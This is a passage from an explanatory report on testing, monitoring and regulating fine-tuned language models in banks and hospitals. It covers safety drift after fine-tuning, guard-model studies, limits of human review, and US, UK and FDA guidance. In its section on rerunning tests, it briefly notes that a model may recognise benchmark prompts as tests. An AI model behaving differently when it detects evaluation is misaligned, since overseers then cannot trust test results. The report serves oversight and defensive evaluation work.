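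A bank that downloads an open model can decide when to replace it, but a firm that rents a model depends on the provider's schedule. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. It set October 23, 2026 as the end date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, and recommended newer general models as replacements. Those models lack the firm's fine-tuning, and the firm may be unable to repeat it on them because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Microsoft will stop running fine-tuned GPT-4o models on March 31, 2027.

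OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare outputs, speed and cost before switching. A bank should include its safety prompts among those requests.

### Rerunning the same tests

The cheapest way to monitor the model is to run a fixed set of prompts through the whole product every week and after every change. If the model refuses fewer of the harmful requests than before, something in the product has probably changed, such as an instruction, a software setting or the supplier's model. This method cannot detect a change in what customers ask. A model might also recognise a well-known benchmark question as a test, so the bank should make its prompts look like real messages.

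Staff should keep these prompts out of the training data. They should also expect false alarms. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a year of testing will produce two or three even if nothing changes, though repeating the test will usually show that they are false.

A firm should keep its prompts and past results on its own systems. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could run such tests, to shut down on November 30, 2026.

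### Reading a random sample

Specialists who read real conversations can find faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a correct answer to a question the customer didn't ask. But they can read only a small share of the traffic.

Suppose that 1% of the bank's conversations contain a fault, and the bank wants to notice if the rate doubles to 2%. A reviewer reads n random conversations and raises an alarm if at least k of them contain a fault. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of an alarm is

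P(alarm) = 1 − Σᵢ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summing over i from 0 to k − 1

In 100 conversations, the reviewer would expect one fault at the normal rate and two at the doubled rate, which are hard to tell apart. An alarm set to go off at four faults would do so by mistake 2% of the time, but would detect the doubling only 14% of the time. In 1,000 conversations, the reviewer would expect 10 faults at the normal rate and 20 at the doubled rate. An alarm set at 16 faults would go off by mistake about 5% of the time and detect the doubling about 84% of the time.

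The reviewer therefore needs to read about 1,000 conversations, which takes 50 hours at three minutes each. At 50 conversations per working day, the reviewer finishes in four weeks. If the bank handles 2,000 conversations a day, the doubled rate will have caused about 560 extra faulty conversations by then. Detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 requires reading about 10,000 conversations. A reviewer who misses half the faults has to read twice as many in either case.

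Reading a random sample of conversations is therefore a good way to find fairly common faults, such as outdated fees. To find rare and serious faults, specialists should also read conversations that a guard has flagged or a customer has complained about. The random sample is still necessary because it can reveal faults that guards and customers miss.

### Guards on live traffic

A guard model can check every message and block a harmful answer before the customer sees it. However, it checks only for the kinds of harm it was trained to detect, and general-purpose guard models cover few financial rules.

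In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a guard model that detects breaches of those rules. They used a language model to extract prohibited conduct from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents, and financial experts helped sort it into 35 types. The same model wrote example questions, and a range of models answered them. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3, a general model with 8 billion weights, to label about 496,000 examples as safe or unsafe. In a final stage, the fine-tuned model practised by writing questions and judging them itself, earning the highest reward for questions it judged correctly half the time.

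Three experts labelled 1,020 pairs of questions and answers for the test. The score, F1, combines precision (P), the share of flagged messages that really are breaches, with recall (R), the share of breaches that the guard flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Model | F1 on questions | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3 | 64.1 |
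| Llama Guard 3 | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion (FinGuard's starting model) | 16.7 | 22.9 |

FinGuard did far better than much larger models, but it would raise many false alarms in live use, where breaches are rarer. In the test, 31% of answers were breaches. If FinGuard's precision and recall on answers were both about 85%, it would wrongly flag about 6.5% of acceptable answers. On a day with 2,000 answers, including 20 breaches, it would catch 17 breaches and raise about 130 false alarms.

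Rules also change, and FinGuard was trained on them as they stood when Dou and colleagues collected the documents. They tested it on unfamiliar policies with 100 questions, all of which involved breaches. It scored 68.4, and 93.6 after training on the new policies. False alarms were impossible in this test, so the scores correspond to catching 52 and 88 of the 100 breaches. A guard that flagged everything would have scored 100, so the test doesn't measure whether the adapted guard still lets legitimate questions through.

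Dou and colleagues found that the financial training did not reduce FinGuard's general safety performance. Its average F1 across eight general benchmarks was 81.0 on questions and 82.4 on answers, compared with 79.2 and 79.6 for its starting model. Qwen3Guard, a general-purpose guard model, scored higher, at 86.8 and 85.9 on its strict setting.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, got a very different result when they fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 harmless general instructions. They gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its replies for words of refusal. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 17 prompts before fine-tuning and none afterward. WildGuard's refusals fell from seven to one, while Llama Guard's rose from one to three.

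A guard model's job is to label messages, so counting its refusals on 20 prompts is a poor test. This is probably why Llama Guard refused only one prompt before training. Granite Guardian's replies after training were incoherent, which a bank would notice quickly. WildGuard's decline is more worrying because it was subtler. In a larger test on four benchmarks, the share of attacks that succeeded against WildGuard rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. Hossain and colleagues then repeated the training with a penalty for disturbing the internal directions that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. This cut the success rate of attacks on WildGuard to 3.6%, and Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts.

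The two studies are compatible. FinGuard was trained to judge whether messages were safe, which is the skill the general benchmarks measure, whereas training a guard on general instructions does not exercise that skill. FinGuard also began as a general model, so its result does not show that a dedicated guard would keep its skills after financial training. A bank that fine-tunes its guard should compare the guard's performance before and after, as well as the assistant's.

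### Complaints and staff corrections

Complaints reveal faults that matter to customers, including some that no test covers. But a customer who doesn't know that a quoted fee is wrong won't complain, and neither will a fraudster who gets help with a forged payslip. The bank should record which version of the product gave each answer, so that staff can trace a complaint to a particular change.

Where staff edit the model's drafts before sending them, their edits are another signal. Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients commonly measure message length and edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the message staff sent, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. A sudden rise in edit distance suggests the drafts have become worse. A fall is harder to interpret, because staff may have stopped reading carefully.

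### Why human approval of each answer is not enough

A bank might require an employee to approve every answer, but people often approve wrong ones. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. All but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics.

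Citations do not necessarily solve this problem. Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 doctors to answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an assistant that cited its sources (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the doctor had been right and the assistant was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, but the result may be relevant to banks because many of their assistants also cite passages.

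Explanations may not help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

The harm from wrong advice can also outweigh the benefit of right advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 AI-assisted assessments by pathology experts. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement 38 times (about 7% of assessments), while right advice led them to correct a wrong one 29 times. The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right. Time pressure did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

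Human review worked better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), in which 66 law students checked whether debt-collection cases met seven legal requirements. Students with an AI assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but relied on some wrong advice. The assistant quoted the relevant lines of the case file, which were often enough to show whether a requirement was met. A medical source can be relevant without settling a diagnosis, which may explain why citations misled the dermatologists. The students also had up to 10 minutes per case, whereas the court's attorneys spend about four.

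In practice, people often skip checks they could easily make. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing each year. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) counted 1,345 incidents by April 2026, involving 509 attorneys and 16 judges. Automated checking is also imperfect. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors that Liu and colleagues planted in legal text, but its F1 of 55.0% implies that about six in ten of its alerts were false.

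Trust seems to reduce checking. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital. The 56 who regularly used AI for clinical documents said they checked 70% of its output line by line, and those who trusted it more checked less. Yet 64% had encountered an error that could have affected a patient. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students, and those who had encountered fabricated citations reported checking more often.

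Review can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. The bank can measure how many errors its own reviewers catch by planting known errors in some drafts, with the software set to block those drafts from reaching customers. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors, the bank should assume they also miss many real ones.

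### Gradual release and a way back

The bank can limit the damage from an undetected fault by releasing a new version of the model to a small, random share of customers first. Comparing the old and new versions over the same period also helps the bank avoid mistaking a seasonal change in enquiries for a change in the model. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has adopted similar ideas in its live testing scheme, as has Utah in its staged physician review of AI prescriptions.

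But faults take longer to detect this way. If 5% of the bank's 2,000 daily conversations go to the new version, the bank will take 10 days to collect the 1,000 conversations it needs to notice that the fault rate has doubled. The bank could instead have the new version answer all live messages without showing customers the answers. This is safer as long as the bank disables the new version's tools, but the bank won't learn how customers would respond.

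The bank also needs a way to return to the earlier version. It should save the old weights together with the instructions, documents and guard settings it approved with them, because restoring only the weights could create a combination that nobody has tested. With LoRA, this takes little storage because only the small added matrices differ between versions. A firm that rents a fine-tuned model can return to an earlier version only until the supplier retires that version. Going back doesn't recall letters already sent or reverse payments already made, so the bank should decide in advance who can switch versions and what evidence is enough to justify switching.

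### Limits on keeping and reading logs

Most of these methods require records of real conversations, which may contain account details, medical histories or legal secrets. As Rao and colleagues at NIST report, sharing personal data in logs without consent can be illegal, and a supplier's privacy commitments to business customers may also prevent sharing. Removing names is not always enough, because the time and details of a conversation can identify someone. Summaries protect people better but leave out details that an investigator may need.

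For a law firm, a question about a planned takeover is confidential even if it names nobody. The firm should be wary of letting a supplier's staff read its logs, so it may have to let only lawyers already working on the matter read them. Those lawyers will know the case well but may be less independent than an outside reader.

A bank can reduce the problem by running its guard on its own computers and keeping the labels and counts longer than the conversations. It can keep results from invented test prompts indefinitely because they contain no customer data. Deleting conversations, however, makes past errors harder to trace. If the bank discovers in June that its model has been misquoting a fee since January, it will need the old conversations to find the customers affected.

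Employees sometimes use AI in ways their organisation cannot monitor. Participants in the NIST workshops worried about employees using AI services on personal devices. At the Romanian hospital, most regular AI users relied on ChatGPT, and a hospital cannot normally read what its staff type into a public chatbot.

### When to repeat the approval tests

The bank should decide in advance which events require revalidation, meaning a repeat of the approval tests. It could use a list like this:

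| Event | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Any further training or repair of the model | All tests |
| A new starting model, including a supplier's replacement | All tests, on the old and new products |
| A change in numerical precision, temperature or reasoning settings | Task and safety tests |
| New standing instructions or a major change to the retrieved documents | Task, safety and over-refusal tests |
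| A new tool or wider permissions | Tests of authorised and forbidden actions |
| A new language, product or group of customers | Tests written for that use |
| A new or retrained guard | Tests of the guard alone and of the whole product |
| A change in law or fees | Specialist questions and the guard's rules |
| A serious incident or an alarm from monitoring | Tests of the suspected fault, then all tests on the corrected version |

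After a small edit to instructions or documents, the bank may need to run only the fixed set of prompts. It should still count these edits, because 20 small edits can amount to a large change. It should also repeat all the tests at a fixed interval, such as once a year, in case it has missed an event that should have triggered them.

After each round of training, the bank should compare the new model with the original model as well as with the version in service. If it compared each version only with the one before, and allowed the share of harmful requests answered to rise by up to 2 percentage points each time, five successive versions could all pass while the total rise reached 10 points.

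## What financial regulators say about testing

Banks relied on models long before chatbots, for example to decide who gets a loan or to estimate losses in a recession. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance known as SR 11-7 on the risk that such models are wrong or that staff misuse them. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, and the OCC announced to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13.

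For this guidance and any other regulator's document, the invented bank needs to know whether it covers a fine-tuned language model, whether fine-tuning counts as a change that calls for revalidation, and whether the regulator asks for tests outside the model's intended task.

### Validation, outcomes analysis and monitoring

The agencies use "validation" to mean checking whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and what its limits are. Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the agencies advise the bank to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to restrict its use or watch it more closely.

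In one part of validation, reviewers check whether the design makes sense by looking at the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. The agencies accept that theory is of limited help with some models, and that comparing them with other models may be more practical. For a fine-tuned model, the obvious comparison is with the starting model.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, which is 200 people, and 300 do. If defaults were independent, the typical chance error would be

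√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

The result is about seven times that far from the prediction, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Defaults tend to cluster in a recession, so the bank would also check whether the economy had changed. Either way, the model needs attention. The agencies suggest that banks set performance thresholds and consider adjusting or redeveloping a model when its results persistently fall outside them.

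A chatbot's answers are rarely shown to be right or wrong in this way, because many of its errors are never discovered. The hypothetical bank therefore has to label answers itself to get evidence of outcomes.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. The agencies also want "effective challenge" throughout a model's life, meaning criticism from people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. An engineer who spent a month fine-tuning the assistant would not be independent enough, however good their tests were.

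### Why the guidance leaves out the bank's assistant

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". A borrower's probability of default is such an estimate, but a paragraph about card fees is not. SR 11-7, the older guidance, also described models as producing quantitative estimates, so it was debatable whether it covered chatbots.

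The guidance in SR 26-2 does not cover a fine-tuned language model that writes replies to customers. In a footnote, the agencies describe generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude both from the guidance. They add that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the right controls for any tool the guidance leaves out.

For some fine-tuned models, it is less clear whether the guidance applies. A bank might train a generative language model to sort enquiries into categories, so that it produces only labels. The agencies apply the guidance to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, but they define neither term, so two banks could reasonably disagree about whether it covers this model. Using a language model to estimate credit risk raises a similar problem, because the output may be the kind of estimate the definition describes even though the footnote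 excludes that kind of technology.

The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and the agencies will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". Because the guidance leaves out generative AI, banks that use it get no advice on it there, but they must still follow the underlying law.

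The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its earlier guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

### What a bank could still take from it

A bank that already has a model risk department will probably apply much of the guidance to its assistant anyway, since the alternative is to invent a separate system. The guidance gives some support for revalidating a model after fine-tuning, because the agencies list the frequency and scope of changes among the factors that should determine when and how a bank validates a model. SR 11-7 called more directly for validation of material changes. Neither document mentions fine-tuning, so the bank has to decide how large a change it is. The experiments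 on refusals suggest that it should count as a large one, since a single pass through harmless data can cut a model's refusal rate by half or more.

The guidance offers less support for testing outside the intended task. The agencies describe testing as a way to check whether a model "performs as intended", and the bank intends its assistant to answer customer enquiries. On a narrow reading, testing the assistant on 500 held-out enquiries would therefore satisfy the guidance.

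The agencies warn that an accurate model can still be risky if people misapply it, and they advise further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. They have in mind a decision by the bank, such as using a mortgage model to price car loans. But customers can extend a chatbot's use without the bank's approval by typing whatever they like.

The bank can avoid this problem by covering refusals in the statement of purpose, which the agencies recommend writing before development begins. A test of refusals looks like an extra if the stated purpose is only "answer questions about accounts", but it checks intended behaviour if the statement adds "and decline to help with fraud or other harm, in any language customers use". The people who validate the model then have a reason to ask for the before-and-after comparison.

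A second difficulty is that the agencies define model risk by its "adverse financial consequences". They advise banks to give the most scrutiny to the most important models, judged partly by exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio that depends on the model, and partly by purpose. Models that help to manage financial risk or meet regulatory requirements rank higher. A customer-service assistant may talk to more members of the public than any other model the bank owns. But it affects no portfolio directly, so a bank that followed this method faithfully could rank it near the bottom and do little more than monitor it.

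Two other passages in the guidance are easier to apply to fine-tuned models. The agencies advise banks to consider risk across models that share data, assumptions or methods. If the invented bank fine-tunes one open model three times, for customer chat, complaint summaries and loan notes, all three versions may inherit the same weakness, so a fault in one is a reason to test the others. The agencies also expect banks to validate products they buy, including customised ones, even when the supplier keeps the code, data or methods secret. They recommend that banks understand the product's design, development data and performance, and keep checking that it is accurate and fit for its purpose. A bank that bought a fine-tuned assistant could reasonably cite this advice when asking the supplier which model it started from and what changed in training.

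### After the April guidance

The OCC announced in its bulletin that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects views and evidence but imposes no duties. It would still give banks and researchers a chance to raise fine-tuning with the agencies, which could ask how banks test a model after changing it.

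*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the umbrella group for state regulators had published questions, documents and risk tiers in September that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them far below the $30 billion at which the federal guidance is mainly aimed. Because the guide is about AI, it could lead examiners to inspect the products that SR 26-2 leaves out.

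Unlike a rule, a guide for examiners does not require banks to run a particular test, but it gives them a reason to test because examiners may ask for the results. How much this helps with fine-tuned models will depend on what the examiner asks for. An examiner can find out whether a bank looked for side effects by requesting results on the same harmful requests before and after training, but will get only accuracy scores by asking just whether the bank tested the model.

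### Britain's reliance on existing duties

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. In a 2025 paper proposing its AI Live Testing scheme, the FCA wrote that it would avoid extra regulation for AI and rely on its existing frameworks. The two most relevant here are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable for parts of a firm's business.

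These duties apply whatever technology a firm uses, so they cover fine-tuned assistants. They set no timetable for retesting a model after it changes, so the case for retesting has to rest on the duties themselves, which include avoiding foreseeable harm to customers. Researchers have now published many examples of harmless training data weakening a model's safeguards, so a bank would find it increasingly difficult to call this effect unforeseeable.

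The same reasoning can support tests outside the intended task, but it doesn't reach every side effect equally well:

- If the assistant recommends an unsuitable investment to a customer who asked about a savings account, the Consumer Duty is plainly relevant.
- If it gives dangerous advice about medicines to a customer who has wandered off the subject, the harm is real but has little to do with a financial product.
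- If it helps a fraudster to forge a payslip, the victim is probably another lender, whom a duty to retail customers does not protect. The bank would have to look to its obligations on financial crime.

A bank that based its test plan only on the Consumer Duty might test carefully for bad advice but neglect the harmful requests on which fine-tuned models most often get worse.

#### The Mills Review

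In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance. The review followed MPs' criticism of regulators (Computer Weekly, *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review*, 2026). According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), it found the current framework a strong foundation but predicted that AI acting on behalf of firms and consumers would put the framework under increasing pressure. The review recommended adapting the framework in a "disciplined and progressive" way.

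A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* lists seven recommendations. The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime stay as they are, though A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. The FCA is also to review its perimeter, the boundary around the activities it regulates, within three to six months. The perimeter matters for fine-tuning because the company that trains a specialist model is often a technology supplier outside it. At present, the bank is responsible for the supplier's changes to the model, which the supplier may not have measured.

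The part of the review closest to testing is about monitoring. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* explains that AI models give variable answers, depend on third-party inputs and may update continuously. Firms therefore need to validate a model when they deploy it and then keep monitoring it for drift (a change in performance during use), deterioration and unusual results. But a fine-tuned model may have lost its refusals before the first customer uses it, and monitoring that starts on release day would use the damaged model as its baseline. The bank also needs to compare the fine-tuned model with the starting model.

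#### The good and poor practice examples

On October 19, 2026, the FCA published the examples of good and poor practice promised in the review, and it updated them on December 1. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws them from supervision, contact with the industry and the FCA's own testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the examples as a way to help firms apply existing rules to AI. They focus on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep services running through disruption).

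Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, summarises the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, with governance lagging behind deployment. Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA detected failings at more than 200 companies, and that lawyers expect it to respond through supervision and enforcement. Latham & Watkins also expects closer scrutiny, and advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and to have evidence ready. For a fine-tuned model, a dated record of tests from before and after fine-tuning would be good evidence. A bank cannot easily create this record later if it has deleted the starting model or changed the product around it.

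O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA also sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers. A regulator concerned with resilience may be thinking mainly of a provider failing or withdrawing a service. But the word also fits the first two premises of the case for release, because a bank that fine-tunes a model and then cites the developer's safety tests is relying on the provider for an assurance about a model the provider has never seen.

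On November 23 the FCA added *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations on AI agents addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The American agencies left agents out of their guidance because they were new, but the FCA has already begun to set expectations for them.

### Testing alongside the regulator

The FCA's most practical contribution may be AI Live Testing, in which the FCA and its technical partner, Advai, help firms develop and assess AI products they are ready to use. Credit Connect's *FCA launches new AI testing initiative* names NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and three smaller firms among the first group. Many of the products serve retail customers, for example by helping them resolve debts or giving them financial advice. The firms are working on how to evaluate AI and monitor it in live use.

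When it proposed the scheme, the FCA said it would explore "output-driven validation", which judges a model by its answers rather than its internal design. This suits fine-tuned language models because nobody can yet reliably tell from the weights whether a model has stopped refusing harmful requests. It also works for a bank that rents a model and has no access to its weights. However, testing outputs reveals only the behaviour that the inputs trigger. A live trial with ordinary customers would produce thousands of questions about cards and hardly any from fraudsters, so the firms would need to add the harmful requests themselves.

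The scheme could help establish what makes a good test. Firms told the FCA during its consultation that they hoped to reach a shared technical understanding of difficult issues such as model validation, bias and robustness. They also wanted the scheme kept separate from ordinary supervision, which is understandable because a bank that expects punishment for a bad result has less reason to run a demanding test. But the separation has a drawback if the seven firms that took part don't share what they learned about failures.

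The Asian Banker's *UK's FCA sharpens AI oversight as banks deploy models at scale* reports that Jessica Rusu of the FCA advised anyone building a model to consider its users, the people they test it on and its likely effects. For the invented bank, that would mean testing in the languages its customers speak and including the few customers who intend harm.

### The Bank of England and Hong Kong

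The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks, wrote a document on model risk in 2023. It is for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard identifies it as SS1/23 in a survey of material relevant to AI in finance from five British bodies.

SS1/23 defines a model more broadly than the American guidance does, because it allows for qualitative outputs as well as quantitative ones, so a chatbot could count as a model. The PRA also expects banks to revalidate models periodically. But its principles, like the American ones, are general. Each bank has to decide whether fine-tuning is a big enough change to bring the next validation forward, and whether validation should include requests unrelated to the model's task.

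QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services* describes discussions between the Bank of England and financial firms in which many participants saw no need yet for detailed guidance on AI. They wanted supervisors instead to share what they had seen other firms do well.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator, has published an account of its trial programme that directly discusses fine-tuned language models, including the use of LoRA and how banks split their data between training and testing. The account describes what banks did but doesn't require them to revalidate fine-tuned models, and the held-out data it describes test only the task the model was fine-tuned for.

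### Whether existing duties are enough

The argument for keeping the current rules is that they already make a firm responsible for the results of its AI, however it built the model. According to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving firms more AI guidance*, the FCA argues that its rulebook is flexible enough, and that the Consumer Duty could lead firms to be open about their use of AI and ensure it does not discriminate. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone takes a similar view in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, adding that firms need different controls for different uses.

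Research on fine-tuning also supports the case against compulsory tests. Side effects vary so much between models, datasets and languages that any fixed list of tests would miss many of them. Benchmarks also give conflicting results for the same model, so a pass could depend on which one the regulator had picked. A bank that passed the official test might feel entitled to do no further testing.

Critics worry that a flexible rule may give firms very little guidance. Linklaters reports that in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called the regulators' approach "wait-and-see" and warned that it exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee wanted comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. Latham & Watkins notes that firms have welcomed the FCA's decision not to write special rules for AI but have struggled to apply the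 existing ones to new situations. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argued that the October examples shed little light on what the FCA expects, and saw a gap in the accountability of senior managers.

The critics have the stronger argument on fine-tuning in particular. General duties work when a firm can see that something might be wrong. When a fine-tuned model stops refusing requests it should refuse, the firm gets no such warning, because the training data look clean, the accuracy score rises and customers are satisfied. An executive could accept full responsibility for the assistant and read every report about it without knowing to ask about refusals. The American exclusion makes this worse, because the banks most used to validating models now have guidance that does not cover the models they understand least.

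Regulators could address safety drift without writing a detailed rule. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, a submission from the industry's lobby group, reports that some of its members would welcome non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios. Others insist that any clarification should address a clearly defined problem, supported by evidence, and should not become a set of prescriptive rules. Safety drift is such a problem, more so than most worries about AI in finance. Researchers have measured it repeatedly, and a regulator could describe it briefly: a bank trains a model on harmless enquiries, checks only its accuracy, and releases an assistant that now helps with requests it used to refuse.

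## What health regulators say about testing

In healthcare, the rules for a fine-tuned model depend first on whether the law counts the product as a medical device. The maker of a device often needs a regulator's permission to sell it, and may need permission again before changing it. Hospitals can use other software without that permission, even if it runs on the same fine-tuned model. The bank asked whether financial guidance covers fine-tuned models, whether it calls for revalidation after fine-tuning, and whether it calls for tests outside the intended task. For a hospital, the answers to these questions depend on whether the product is a medical device.

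### Where the FDA draws the line

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to a discussion paper it issued in August 2026. The quotation appears in an account of the paper by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, titled *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Broadly, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The same open model can therefore be part of a device in one product and not in another.

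In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition. FDA training slides list them, and they include administrative support, patient records and some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps with decisions about a patient's care. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, covers the four conditions that decision support must meet to escape regulation as a device:

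- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports the decisions of a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* compares it with the 2022 version and finds that the agency now more readily accepts software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA also added examples that may affect the use of language models to write summaries.

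The last condition is a weak safeguard against the side effects of fine-tuning. It requires that a professional be able to check a recommendation, but in the experiments on human review, many of the doctors given faulty drafts sent them anyway.

General chat products are harder to classify. A company that never presents its chatbot as medical can argue that it has no medical purpose, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. If the product does have a medical purpose and advises patients directly, the decision-support exemption does not apply, because it covers only advice to professionals. The August discussion paper does not settle the matter. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA acknowledges that some or all current uses of generative AI in healthcare may fall outside its focus, but does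 not say which.

The FDA suggests that it will consider more than how a product is labeled. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a conversation can begin with general information and end with telling the patient what to do, and that the FDA is considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes any difference. Innolitics interprets the paper as saying that it does not.

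If the FDA judges a product by how directive its answers are, fine-tuning could change how the FDA classifies it. Suppose a company fine-tunes a health-information chatbot on thousands of doctors' replies, most of which tell the patient what to do. The chatbot may start giving instructions too, even though the company hasn't changed its marketing.

### Hospital notes, summaries and messages

According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has previously signalled that some clinical documentation software counts as administrative support, which does not need to meet the four conditions. The January guidance adds an example of a documentation tool that may offer a diagnostic recommendation, provided that it does not analyse the underlying image and bases the recommendation on well-understood and accepted sources.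 Covington finds it unclear how the FDA views the many other documentation tools on sale.

A fine-tuned scribe that writes up what the doctor and patient said is therefore probably not a device. The same probably goes for a tool that only summarizes a patient's record, though it comes closer to being a device if it adds a likely diagnosis. Drafting a message to a patient about an appointment is administrative, but a draft that tells the patient to double a dose is clinical advice. That draft might qualify for the decision-support exemption if a doctor reviews it before it is sent. If the software sends the message itself, the exemption no longer fits because the patient is relying on the advice directly. Crowell & Moring advises makers of documentation tools that also generate clinical content to reconsider whether their products are outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

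FDA oversight therefore covers a fine-tuned model only as part of a device. Hospitals are most likely to fine-tune language models for tasks such as note-taking, and software for these tasks mostly does not count as a device. An AI scribe can still harm a patient by leaving an allergy out of a note.

Even among the devices it regulates, the FDA has little experience with language models. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, and reports that none appears to use generative AI. Innolitics disagrees, citing UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two sources may define generative AI devices differently, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as using a language model to hold the conversation, with a fixed protocol behind it.

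### Changes approved in advance

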